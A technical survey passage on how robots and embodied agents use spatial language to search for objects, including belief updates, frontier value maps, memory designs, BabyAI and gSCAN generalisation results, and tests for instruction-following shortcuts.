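Suppose an agent in a hallway has to find "the chair beside the bed" and can see neither the chair nor the bed. The agent can use the description to recognize the target, since a chair counts only if it stands beside a bed. It can also use the description to decide where to look. Beds are usually in bedrooms, so the agent can leave the kitchen until last.

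In the formal definition of the task, the instruction selects a reward but does not change the world, so it specifies only what the agent should accept as the target. But speakers usually know something about the place they are describing and choose words that fit it, so their words also give the agent information about the state x, much as a glimpse of a pillow through a doorway would.

An agent can keep track of such information as a **belief**, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. Let b(s) be the probability that the target is at location s. When new evidence e arrives, Bayes' rule gives

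b′(s) = η · Pr(e | s) · b(s),

where Pr(e | s) is the probability of that evidence if the target is at s, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Treating a sentence as an observation

*Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments* (Zheng, Bayazit and colleagues, 2020) describes SLOOP, a search system from Brown University that applies this rule to sentences as well as camera views. A simulated robot has a map of streets and named buildings, divided into a 41 by 41 grid of 5-metre cells, but doesn't know where the target is. Its sensor covers a 45-degree fan that reaches only 3 to 5 cells. Someone who knows where the target is describes its location, for example as "the red Honda is behind Belmont, near Hi-Lo".

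A parser turns the sentence into triples of target, relation and landmark: (red car, behind, Belmont) and (red car, near, Hi-Lo). It extracted at least one triple from 1,521 of the 1,650 descriptions that online workers wrote.

"Behind" also needs a frame of reference. A small convolutional network looks at a 28 by 28 pixel picture of the map, centred on the landmark, with streets and other buildings in different shades. It outputs one angle, its estimate of the direction the speaker meant. The researchers trained it on 273 directions they had inferred from the workers' sentences without seeing the targets. In cities absent from its training data, its errors for "front" and "behind" were close to the disagreement between human annotations. It had learned that the front of a building usually faces the street. The surroundings helped little with "left" and "right", because many workers meant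 the left or right of the map.

SLOOP then scores every cell s for each relation r:

Pr(r | s) = cos φ · exp(−D² / 2σ²).

D is the distance from the cell to the landmark, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. φ is the angle between the direction that the relation calls for and the direction from the landmark to the cell. Relations such as "near" leave out the cosine. If a description contains several relations, SLOOP multiplies their scores. (The published formula takes the absolute value of the cosine, which would make a place in front of a building score as highly as one behind it. The example below sets negative cosines to zero instead.)

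### A belief update by hand

Suppose a robot is looking for the ice cream truck, and a passer-by says it is behind the ticket booth (T). The truck is in one of five places, each with probability 0.2 before the robot hears the sentence. SLOOP predicts that "behind" means up the page.

```
.  C  .
.  .  .
.  A  B
D  T  .
.  E  .
```

Let σ be 2 cells. A is one cell behind the booth, so its score is 1 × exp(−1/8) = 0.88. B is √2 cells away at an angle of 45 degrees, so its score is 0.71 × exp(−2/8) = 0.55. C is three cells behind and scores 0.32. D is at the side and E is in front, so both score 0.

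Those zeros are risky because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the robot could never conclude that the speaker had meant the other side of the booth. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tried mixing several readings of a sentence. In one version, the reading above gets a weight of 0.8, and a reading that treats every relation as "near" gets 0.2. D and E then score 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18.

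The robot looks at A and B and sees no truck. If its detector detects a visible truck nine times out of ten, the robot multiplies its belief in A and B by 0.1 and rescales. Then it looks at C and again sees no truck.

| Place | "Behind" only: after the sentence | A and B empty | C empty too | Mixed readings: after the sentence | A and B empty | C empty too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
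| A | 50% | 19% | 50% | 41% | 11% | 17% |
| B | 31% | 12% | 31% | 28% | 7% | 11% |
| C | 18% | 69% | 18% | 15% | 39% | 6% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 21% | 33% |

With the single reading, the robot's belief returns to where it started after two empty looks, because the probabilities of all three places have fallen by the same factor. The robot would then go round the back of the booth again. With mixed readings, it now gives D and E a combined probability of about two thirds. It has come to doubt its interpretation of "behind" without needing a rule for when to do so.

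### Choosing where to look

The most probable location may be far away, so a belief alone doesn't determine what the robot should do next. SLOOP uses a planner called POMCP, which runs 1,000 simulations before every step. Each simulation draws a target location from the belief, tries a sequence of actions with the target there and records the reward. The robot then takes the action with the highest average reward. It can turn by 45 degrees, move forward 15 metres or declare that it has found the target. The reward is -10 for a move, +1,000 for a correct declaration and -1,000 for a wrong one.

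The researchers ran 200 searches across Austin, Cleveland, Denver, Honolulu and Washington. For each city, they used a frame network trained on the other four. They compared SLOOP with a keyword method that spreads probability evenly over the landmarks in the description and ignores words like "behind".

Zheng's doctoral thesis, *Generalized Object Search* (2023), breaks down the results for the shortest sensor range, using parses that people had corrected. The table gives the average discounted reward with its 95% margin, and the last column uses a mixture of four readings.

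| Relations in the description | Searches | Keyword method | SLOOP, one reading | SLOOP, mixed readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 234 ± 73 | 321 ± 64 | 289 ± 66 |
| 2 | 83 | 179 ± 69 | 264 ± 62 | 286 ± 61 |
| 3 | 14 | 27 ± 166 | 115 ± 202 | 215 ± 201 |

Zheng's conclusion that SLOOP's advantage grows with the complexity of the description is true only of the mixed version, whose lead rises from 55 to 107 to 188 points. With a single reading, the lead stays between 85 and 88. The figures for three relations come from 14 searches and could easily differ in another sample.

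The results for individual words show where the advantage comes from.

| Word in the description | Searches | Keyword method | SLOOP, one reading | SLOOP, mixed readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near | 35 | 98 | 281 | 249 |
| between | 25 | 21 | 173 | 176 |
| front | 25 | 247 | 169 | 161 |
| front, predicted frame pointing towards the target | 15 | 256 | 422 | 223 |
| front, predicted frame pointing elsewhere | 10 | 281 | −209 | 94 |

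SLOOP gains most from words that need no frame of reference. For "front", it did worse on average than a method that ignores the word, although the error margins overlap. A correct frame helps a lot, but the network got it wrong in 10 of 25 searches. A robot that uses a wrong frame searches the wrong side of the building. Mixing the readings limits this damage but also reduces the benefit when the frame is right.

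Zheng also connected SLOOP to a Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a laboratory. The robot quickly narrowed its search when told "the book is in front of the monitor", but searched all over the lab without that sentence. However, someone had first driven the robot around to build a map of the landmarks, and a robot in an unfamiliar home has no such map.

### Exploring with a value map

Without a map, the agent has to draw one as it goes. Most current systems search by visiting **frontiers**, the boundaries between the explored and unexplored parts of the floor. The simplest rule is to go to the nearest one. Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues (2023), in *VLFM*, introduced a way to let the text choose. Their robot has a colour and depth camera, and it works like this:

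1. The robot turns a full circle. From the depth images, it draws a floor map of obstacles and marks the midpoint of each frontier.
2. An image-text model, BLIP-2, scores how well the current view matches the sentence "Seems like there is a chair ahead", with the name of the target filled in.
3. The robot projects this score onto the part of the floor map that the camera can see, leaving out areas behind obstacles. The result is a **value map**.
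4. It drives to the frontier with the highest value and repeats the process.
5. A separate object detector runs throughout. When it reports the target, the robot goes there and stops.

The camera often sees the same patch of floor twice. The robot then averages the old and new values, weighting each by a confidence

c = cos²( (θ / θ_max) · π/2 ),

where θ is the angle between the patch and the centre of the view and θ_max is the angle at the edge. Suppose a patch two thirds of the way to the edge gets a value of 0.30, with confidence 0.25. Later it lies in the centre of a view that scores 0.50, with confidence 1. Its new value is (1 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.30) / 1.25 = 0.46.

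VLFM needs no training on the search task. On HM3D, a set of scanned homes, it found an object of the right category in 52.5% of episodes, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method without such training. PIRLNav, which learned from 77,000 human demonstrations, succeeded more often (64.1%) but took longer routes.

Failing to find the target in a place lowers a belief that it is there, but it doesn't lower the place's score in a value map, which measures only how much the place looks like somewhere the target would be. A kitchen without a kettle still looks like a place for kettles, and the robot leaves it only because it has explored the room and no frontier remains there. If the detector missed the kettle, nothing in VLFM sends the robot back, whereas the robot at the ticket booth would eventually return. When VLFM runs out of frontiers, it stops and the episode counts as a failure.

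Newer systems mostly change how they score the frontiers. *LERR-Nav* (2026) has a language model list objects that are likely to be near the target, such as a bathtub for a toilet. It compares the view with these objects as well as the target, and includes distance in the score. In *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026), each object the robot has seen raises the score of the floor around it, and objects more relevant to the task raise it more. *ViTL* (2026) writes letters on the camera image where the frontiers are and asks a VLM which letter to head for. *OpenFrontier* (2026) also marks the frontiers on the image, but has the VLM give each one a probability of leading to the goal. *OpenFrontier* then combines this probability with an estimate of how much unseen space lies beyond the frontier.

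These methods all use the text to decide where to look, which nearly doubled Context-Nav's success rate.

### Four kinds of memory

An agent that searches for long enough will see useful things before it needs them. It might pass a bed on the way to a chair and later have to find "the lamp beside the bed". How it can use its earlier view of the bed depends on how it stores its observations.

| Memory | What it keeps | Use for a later instruction | Main weakness |
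| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent state | A fixed list of numbers that the network rewrites at every step | Only if the network happened to keep the right details | Nobody can inspect or correct it |
| Map | Scores or image features for each patch of floor | Good with features, poor with scores for a single target | Needs depth and an accurate position |
| Object graph | Objects, their positions and the relations between them | Good for any object the detector recorded | A missed or mislabelled object is lost |
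| Stored images | Pictures, and where the agent took them | Good for anything visible in the pictures | Says little about distances and layout |

VLFM builds its value map for one target, so the scores are useless for a new instruction. MLFM, from Raychaudhuri and colleagues, stores a map of image features that it can compare with any new text. The map's height layers also let MLFM search for spatial relations. For "the candle on the nightstand", it looks for a cell that matches "candle" directly above a layer that matches "nightstand". While the map is still sparse, MLFM accepts a location only if an object detector confirms the match.

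### Stored images in PlaNaVid

PlaNaVid, the agent that Miao and colleagues built for LangMap, works from plain camera images. It adds a memory to Uni-NaVid, a network that turns images and text directly into movements.

PlaNaVid keeps at most 50 pictures. When it exceeds that limit, it deletes the picture that was taken soonest after the one before it. With pictures from steps 0, 10, 20, 24 and 40, for example, it would delete the one from step 24. This keeps the pictures spread over the whole journey. When a new goal arrives, PlaNaVid selects ten pictures, starting with the latest and repeatedly adding the one least like those already selected. A VLM chooses the most promising picture and a direction to face. The agent retraces its steps to that spot, and Uni-NaVid takes over from there.

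Miao and colleagues tested this in 720 episodes with five goals in a row.

| Agent | Success rate | SPL | First two goals both reached | Seconds per goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uni-NaVid, no added memory | 34.4% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 19.0 |
| PlaNaVid-7B | 42.8% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 19.7 |
| MTU3D | 41.2% | 24.3% | 11.0% | 52.1 |

MTU3D builds a three-dimensional map from panoramic images, and the simulator gives it the shortest path to any point it chooses. PlaNaVid has a single camera and must find its own path. Its 1.6-point lead over MTU3D could be chance, but even a tie would be impressive with so much less information. When both had the same field of view, PlaNaVid led by 4.8 points. MTU3D's higher SPL means it took shorter routes, at least partly because it had the simulator's help and never had to retrace its path.

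Most of PlaNaVid's gain comes from having any memory. Keeping every picture, about 656 per episode, raised the success rate to 40.4%. Choosing diverse pictures added most of the remaining gain, and limiting memory to 50 pictures did not hurt performance. With a single goal per episode, PlaNaVid's success rate was only 1.4 points higher than Uni-NaVid's, as one would expect when there is almost nothing to remember.

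### Objects and frontiers in one graph

An agent with a memory has to choose between going to something it has seen and exploring further. VLFM always explores until its detector reports the target. *STEGNav* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts both options into a single graph. Each object in the graph has a position, a room, a picture and a score for how well it fits the instruction. Each frontier has a walking distance, an estimate of how much unexplored space lies beyond it, and links to nearby objects. A VLM reads the graph as text and picks one object or one frontier as the next destination.

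STEGNav also keeps two memory lists. The short-term list holds its last 20 decisions with the routes it took, so that the VLM can detect when the agent is going in circles. The long-term list holds up to eight targets that the agent has found and checked in the current episode.

On GOAT-Bench, where each goal is given as a category, a description or a picture, STEGNav succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier method and 47.2% for MTU3D. Some of that lead may come from a stronger vision-language model, but the researchers also added STEGNav's parts one by one, using the same model throughout. This test covered 278 goals.

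| Version | All goals | Goals given as a description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No object graph | 45.7% | 41.8% |
| Object graph | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| … with each object scored against the instruction | 59.4% | 55.6% |
| … with frontiers in the graph | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| … with both memory lists | 70.9% | 63.7% |

The graph itself gives the largest gain, followed by putting the frontiers next to the objects. Adding the memory lists, the final step, helped little with described goals. The percentages suggest there were about 91 such goals, so this step made a difference of two goals.

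Poor exploration remained the largest cause of failure, accounting for 45 of 123 failures with the basic object graph and 27 of 81 with the complete system. Confusing the target with another object in the same category caused only 6 of the 81.

When any object of a category would do, STEGNav found a target more often than VLFM but searched less efficiently. On two versions of HM3D, its success rates were 64.0% and 69.4%, against 52.5% and 63.6% for VLFM, while its success weighted by path length (SPL) was 29.8% and 28.2%, against 30.4% and 32.5%.

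### Relations whose objects come into view separately

An agent told to "find a chair next to a plant" may see the chair from the doorway and the plant only from the far corner. For such instructions, the agent in *S³-Nav* (Lee and Cho, 2026) keeps a list of objects with their positions and a separate list of confirmed relations. After seeing both objects, it checks their recorded positions and confirms "next to" if they are at most 1.8 metres apart horizontally and, when it has height estimates, at most 0.85 metres apart vertically.

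A language model proposes the next move, but a separate program decides whether the robot may stop. The robot may approach a chair based on an unconfirmed pair, but it may stop only if the relation is confirmed and a recent measurement shows that the chair is between 0.5 and 0.9 metres away.

Lee and Cho grouped tasks by whether both objects are visible from the start or at least one is not. They ran each task five times in simulation. The language model received either every record in memory or the 14 that ranked highest for the goal. The table gives the number of successes, judged by the simulator's own records.

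| Instruction | Both objects visible at the start? | All records | Top 14 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair next to a plant | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Vase on a chair | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Plant next to a chair, other building set | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Chair next to a plant | no | 3 | 5 |
| Chair next to a plant, with a distractor | no | 1 | 5 |
| Chair next to a plant, other building set | no | 2 | 5 |

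With all the records, the robot succeeded 14 times out of 15 when it could see both objects at the start and 6 times out of 15 when it could not. With the shorter list of 14 records, the gap disappeared. The gap may be due to the limit on the model's input rather than to too much memory confusing the model. Across the experiments, eight runs with all the records ended because the text no longer fitted into the model's input, and no runs with 14 records ended this way.

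The researchers also removed the memory of objects and relations from one step to the next. On the task with a distractor, successes fell from five out of five to none. In one of those runs, the robot confirmed the relation while it was still too far from the chair to stop, and by the next step it had lost the confirmation. Part of this result follows from the stopping rule, which requires a confirmed relation. Up close, the chair may fill the camera's view and leave the plant outside it, so the robot can hardly meet this requirement without memory.

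### Commit to the chair or look for the bed?

Such a search is hardest when the target may be in view but its reference object isn't. For example, an agent told to find "the chair beside the bed" may see a chair but no bed. It could accept the chair as the target, look around it for a bed, or move on.

Let p be the probability that this is the right chair, and let c be the share of the space around it that the agent has already checked without finding a bed. The same reasoning as for an object that may be missing from a room gives the new probability:

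p′ = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

With p = 0.4, checking half of the space without finding a bed lowers the probability to 25%, and checking nine tenths lowers it to 6%. This assumes that the agent would recognise a bed if it saw one. If its detector often misses beds, failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none is there.

SLOOP's rewards illustrate when an agent should commit. Accepting the chair at p = 0.4 earns 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −200 points on average. Suppose the agent could find out whether there is a bed by taking three more steps, each with a 10-point penalty. Looking first then earns an average of 0.4 × 1,000 − 30 = 370 points, even if the agent gives up whenever it finds no bed. Committing at once is better only if p is above 97%. If a wrong choice carried no penalty, an agent with nowhere else to search should take the chair.

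None of the systems above makes this calculation for a missing reference object. SLOOP doesn't need to, because its landmarks are already on the map. VLFM accepts the first chair its detector reports. Context-Nav goes once to the nearest unexplored part of the room and then resumes its search. In STEGNav, the VLM makes the choice using a graph that contains both the chair and the frontiers. S³-Nav can approach the chair but can't stop until it has confirmed the relation.

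S³-Nav's experiments come closest to testing this case, but they don't isolate it because their "not visible" tasks include any start from which the robot cannot see the chair, the plant or both. A direct test would hide only the plant and keep a chair in view, which would be the right chair in half of the episodes and a wrong one in the other half.

S³-Nav's caution also has a drawback, which appeared when Lee and Cho replaced the language model with fixed rules for choosing the next move. On the task with a distractor and all the records, this version succeeded in one of five runs. Its average time of 493 seconds, with a standard deviation of 239, is consistent with one run of about a minute and four that reached the 600-second limit. In those four runs, the robot never settled on the right chair, though it apparently never accepted the wrong one.

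## What agents must be trained on to learn such instructions

To follow "pick up the ball on your left", an agent must first learn to connect those words to what it sees. **Sample efficiency** is how little training it needs to do this. For BabyAI, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured it as the fewest demonstrations or reinforcement learning episodes an agent needs to succeed at least 99% of the time. **Generalisation to new combinations** means succeeding when familiar words appear in combinations that never occurred in training. For example, an agent that has learned about red balls and blue boxes should also be able to find a red box.

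### What BabyAI agents needed in 2018

For imitation learning, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on sets of demonstrations from the BabyAI bot, each set about 15% larger than the last. They then fitted a curve to the success rates to estimate how many demonstrations are needed for a 99% success rate. For reinforcement learning, they ran each experiment ten times and counted episodes. The ranges below are 99% intervals.

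| Level | Task | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoToRedBallGrey | Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball among mixed objects | 49,700–62,000 | 261,100–333,600 |
| GoToLocal | Go to the described object | 148,500–193,200 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by relative location | 204,300–241,200 | 1,447,000–1,643,000 |
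| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 244,600–322,700 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |
| GoTo | Go to the described object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,100–408,500 | 816,000–1,964,000 |

GoToRedBall and GoToLocal use the same kinds of room and distractors. In GoToRedBall the target is always the red ball, so the agent can ignore the text. In GoToLocal the agent has to use the text, which roughly triples the number of demonstrations it needs.

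These numbers are far too high for a human teacher. At ten seconds each, 200,000 demonstrations would take about 14 weeks of full-time work. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient.

Better-chosen demonstrations helped, but not nearly that much. When the bot demonstrated only missions that the agent had failed, the agent needed 93,000 to 107,000 demonstrations to learn GoToLocal. It needed only 74,200 to 81,800 when they came from another agent trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps because the two agents had the same kind of network. But training that other agent had taken about a million episodes.

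### Does "on your left" take more training?

PickupLoc takes more demonstrations to learn than GoToLocal, but the difference can't be attributed to location language alone. PickupLoc also replaces "go to" with "pick up", so the agent has to learn another action.

Training on GoToLocal first reduced the number of demonstrations needed for PickupLoc to between 71,200 and 88,900. This range must exclude the GoToLocal demonstrations, because GoToLocal alone takes at least 148,500. Together, the two stages take about as many demonstrations as learning PickupLoc from scratch, or slightly more, so training on GoToLocal first saves demonstrations only if the agent needs to learn GoToLocal anyway.

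The choice of first level matters too. GoToObjMaze has a single object in nine rooms. Agents that trained on it first needed 444,000 to 602,000 demonstrations to learn GoTo, instead of 341,000 to 409,000. With only one object to find, they may have learned to ignore the text.

Two larger levels, Synth and SynthLoc, give a cleaner test of location language because they require the same skills, except that SynthLoc adds location phrases. After a million demonstrations, agents succeeded 97.3% of the time on Synth and 97.9% on SynthLoc, a difference of three episodes out of 512. Location phrases evidently do not make the task much harder when training data is plentiful, and they may even make the search easier by telling the agent which way to go. But neither agent reached 99%, so this comparison gives no estimate of how many extra demonstrations the phrases require.

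### Later methods and language models

*BabyAI 1.1* raised scores by changing the network. *GRACE* (2025) instead reduces the number of demonstrations needed. It uses a language model to infer a reward function from the demonstrations, then trains an agent on that reward by trial and error. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task |
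| --- | --- | --- |
| A version of GoToLocal | 64% | 97% |
| Open a door described by its location | 39% | 100% |
| PickupLoc | 21% | 26% |
| Pick up an object in a maze | 10% | 9% |

Eight demonstrations can evidently be enough to infer a task's reward, but the agent still has to practise the task. On PickupLoc, even training with the true reward led to only 21% success, so the difficulty was learning to act on the reward within the training allowed.

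Language models have already learned what "red" and "left" mean from text, so researchers often test them on BabyAI without training them on it. The agent receives a text description of its view and chooses an action. *Bayesian Language Decision* (November 2026) varied how many past steps one such agent received, using the same 125 missions each time.

| Past steps shown | Missions completed |
| --- | --- |
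| 0 | 17 (14%) |
| 4 | 68 (54%) |
| 8 | 75 (60%) |
| 12 | 74 (59%) |

Knowing the words is of little use to an agent that forgets what it has just done. The history could help it remember objects that have gone out of view, or simply notice that its last action failed. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. (A second model, which made plans, always received the last four steps.)

A model called Jev had serious trouble noticing when its moves were blocked. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), it completed 20.8% of 250 missions, including half of the "go to" missions but only 2% of the "put next to" ones. It chose to go forward on 64% of its steps, and 96% of its forward moves after the first step ran into an object or a wall. Even after three identical observations, it went forward again. A prompt that explained the actions and warned that obstacles block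 movement raised its success rate only to 25.6%. Two open models did worse, with Qwen completing 16.8% of missions and Gemma 4.8%.

Other language models have done much better. GPT-4o scored 78% on BabyAI in the BALROG collection of games, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. The prompts and missions differ, so these scores don't show a trend over time. Describing the view in words also removes part of the problem. Paglieri (2025) reports in *BALROG* that several models did worse across the games when they also received images.

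A newer approach uses a language model to write the policy. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various environments. Codex wrote programs that chose the actions, and no language model ran during the tests. Across benchmarks that included BabyAI, these programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. However, BabyAI's source code contains the exact rule for "on your left", so an agent that can read the code doesn't have to learn the phrase from examples. A robot in a home has no such code.

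### New combinations of known words

High scores on BabyAI are weak evidence that an agent can handle new combinations. The SynthLoc level has only about a hundred descriptions of movable objects, so a million demonstrations cover each one thousands of times. *FOSSIL* (2025) points out that BabyAI has no setting that makes the test missions differ systematically from the training missions, and introduces BabyAI-XGEN, a version with such a setting.

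gSCAN was designed for this purpose. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, paired instructions such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" with grids of 6 by 6 cells. A network trains on more than 300,000 demonstrations and must output the entire sequence of actions correctly. It receives the whole grid at once, as it does in the two datasets that build on gSCAN, described below. None of the three therefore tests whether an agent can search for something out of view.

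Each gSCAN test uses a combination that is absent from the training data. The table compares the recurrent network from Ruis and colleagues with the 2021 attention model from Qiu and colleagues, whose results on spatial relations appeared earlier.

| What was new in the test | Recurrent network | Attention model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the layout | 97.7% | 99.95% |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
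| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5% | 99.98% |
| Targets south-west of the agent | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| "Cautiously", after a single example | 0% | 0% |

The attention model almost solved the tests that depend on identifying an object. The main difficulty in the last three tests is movement. When commands included "while spinning", the model stopped at the right cell 88% of the time but usually got the sequence of actions wrong. When the target was to the south-west, Ruis and colleagues' network usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn, even though its attention was on the correct cell.

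Qiu and colleagues therefore added their spatial-relation task, where the target is harder to identify. It has about 260,000 examples, built from 18 sentence templates.

They also measured how much data the attention model needed. On most tests in both tasks, its scores fell sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the examples (144,000 for the original task and 104,000 for the spatial one). Removing the noun "cylinder" and the relation "next to" from the spatial task left about 74,000 examples, and the model needed more than 80% of them, or about 59,000.

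### Distractors that make words unnecessary

A test of new combinations works only if the agent has to combine the words. Whether it does depends on the other objects in the grid. Consider "walk to the yellow square":

| Other objects in the grid | What the agent must use | Share of gSCAN's "yellow square" test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blue circle | Either word | 1.4% |
| A blue square | "Yellow" | 25.2% |
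| A yellow circle | "Square" | 10.6% |
| A blue square and a yellow circle | Both words | 62.7% |

*ReaSCAN*, by Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, reports that one word was enough to find the target in more than a third of the test grids. For example, an agent told to find a yellow square could ignore "square" and look for anything yellow. It would always succeed in about 27% of the test grids, and sometimes in the rest by luck.

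The test of "small" had a similar weakness. When an instruction gave a size, a colour and a shape, gSCAN always included two objects of that colour and shape in different sizes. An agent that ignored the size still had a 50% chance of choosing the right object. The recurrent network scored 53% on these instructions, so it had probably learned nothing useful about "small".

Wu and colleagues' own dataset, ReaSCAN, uses longer instructions and chooses distractors that match part of the sentence. For example, take "walk to the square that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle". The grid may contain

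- a circle that meets both location conditions but has the wrong shape
- a square in the right column but the wrong row, or the reverse
- a square that would be the target if the words describing the cylinder and the circle changed places.

The last kind makes word order matter. In gSCAN, one could shuffle the words of any instruction without losing information.

To see how much the distractors matter, Wu and colleagues also built a version of the two-condition instructions with random distractors. They trained and tested separate networks on each version. The recurrent network from gSCAN scored 89.8% with random distractors and 52.8% with chosen distractors. A graph network, which passes information between objects, scored 98.0% and 96.9%. The recurrent network had apparently relied on easy grids, while the graph network had learned to use the whole sentence.

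The graph network still had difficulty with new combinations. When red squares were targets for the first time, it scored 80% on gSCAN but only 42% on ReaSCAN. ReaSCAN's longer sentences may explain some of that drop. When one condition was nested inside another for the first time, the network scored 22%.

A distractor can't force an agent with a limited view to use a word if the agent never sees the distractor. If the blue square is in a room the agent doesn't enter, the agent can ignore "yellow" and still succeed. A fair test of search would need distractors that the agent is likely to see before the target.

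### How the agent's viewpoint affects learning

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents with a limited view generalised better than agents that saw everything from a fixed viewpoint.

The main experiment had ten objects and a bed. The agents learned by reinforcement learning to pick up each of the ten objects, but they practiced putting only three of them on the bed. In the test, they had to put one of the other seven there. Each figure is an average over five agents.

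| World and view | Success with the seven new objects |
| --- | --- |
| Grid, whole room from a fixed viewpoint | 40% |
| Grid, 5 by 5 cells centred on the agent | 60% |
| Grid, whole room always in view, centred on the agent | 64% |
| Three-dimensional room, seen in first person | 63% |

The third row is a control. Unlike the first view, the second both hides part of the room and moves with the agent. When Hill and colleagues kept the moving viewpoint but made the window large enough to show the whole room, the agents did about as well, so the gain came from the viewpoint. With a fixed view, the agent first has to work out where it is in the picture. In a centred view it is always in the same place, so an object one cell to its left always appears at the same spot.

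When part of the room was hidden, the agents took longer to learn, and their success rate on the training tasks was 93% instead of 99%. The difference between the success rates on new objects, 60% and 64%, was not statistically significant, although with only five agents per condition a small effect could easily go undetected.

BabyAI's agent already has this advantage, since it always occupies the same cell of its 7 by 7 view. This makes it harder to use the paired datasets from Younis and colleagues, which offer each level with either the partial view or the full grid. If the full grid is drawn from a fixed viewpoint, the two versions differ in both viewpoint and how much they show. A third version, with the full grid centred on the agent, would separate the two effects.

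Moving around may also help. Hill and colleagues trained one network to choose between two objects in a single still image, and an almost identical network to walk to the correct object. On new pairings of colour and shape, the first network was right 80% of the time and the second 100%. The walking agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which gave it more varied training images for the same instructions.

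The number of different words mattered as well. In another experiment, agents in a room with two objects learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box". The test used "not" with object names that had never followed it in training.

| Objects used with "not" in training | Success with other objects |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

The agents trained on six objects did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as "one of the other five". Applying "not" to more objects in training makes that interpretation harder to learn.

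### From template sentences to human ones

Baby Language and the gSCAN instructions come from fixed grammars, while people phrase the same request in many ways. *From Templates to Natural Language* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tested whether training on template sentences prepares a model for human ones. A language model reads an instruction and writes code that arranges coloured screws, nuts, washers and bridges on a board of 8 by 8 cells.

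The two kinds of instruction differ most in how they describe locations. A template gives a row and column for every part, while a person might give coordinates for the first part and then ask for a washer below the right side of the bridge. The model must keep track of where the bridge is to work out the washer's cell.

Kranti and colleagues trained the models on template instructions for 2,240 boards and tested them on human-written instructions. Simple boards have no repeated pattern, while regular boards repeat an arrangement.

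| Model | Simple boards, before training | Simple boards, after | Regular boards, before training | Regular boards, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7% | 59% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14% | 48% | 20% | 23% |

Template training clearly helped with human instructions for simple boards. It helped much less with regular boards, which Kranti and colleagues attribute to ambiguous references. When a board has several identical parts, "the bridge" may fit more than one. Regular boards are also harder in themselves, with a human baseline of 76% compared with 98% on simple boards, so human wording cannot explain the whole drop.

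Training on templates can also make a model worse at other tasks. One benchmark uses human instructions for tidying a home. On tasks with objects absent from the benchmark's examples, this training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 82% to 95% but lowered the 7B version's from 55% to 0%. The score of zero suggests that the smaller model had started giving every answer in the wrong format.

Human wording is sometimes easier for agents to follow than machine-generated wording. In the LangMap study (2026), GPT-4o did better with descriptions written by people than with those written by a vision-language model. But these people could see the objects similar to the target, so their descriptions were probably clearer than what people would say to a robot at home.

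Neither study tests how well an agent trained on templates follows instructions written by people when it has to search. One could test this in BabyAI by having people describe the target in their own words, while keeping the rooms and the automatic checker the same.

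## Following the instruction or repeating a habit

An agent can complete a task without following the instruction. Suppose a robot arm has practised in a scene where the instruction was always "put the soup in the basket". If it puts the soup in the basket again, the success rate doesn't show whether it used the words or would do the same thing in that scene whatever anyone told it.

A **shortcut** is a cue that predicted the right action in training but is not what the instruction means. Robot arms show two kinds:

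- With a **scene shortcut**, the arm goes where this scene's usual task leads, even when the instruction asks for something else.
- With an **instruction shortcut**, the arm goes where the named object stood in training, even when the object is now somewhere else.

To detect these shortcuts, a tester has to move the object or change the request so that the shortcut and the instruction lead to different actions. For example, the soup could be at place A and the milk at place B, while in the milk's own training scene the milk was at place C.

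| Test | Following the instruction | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the soup and the milk, ask for the soup | B | A | A |
| Leave everything in place, ask for the milk | B | A | C |

Moving the object shows that an agent is using a shortcut, but not which of the two. Changing the request shows which one, as long as A and C are different places.

### Scenes that give the task away

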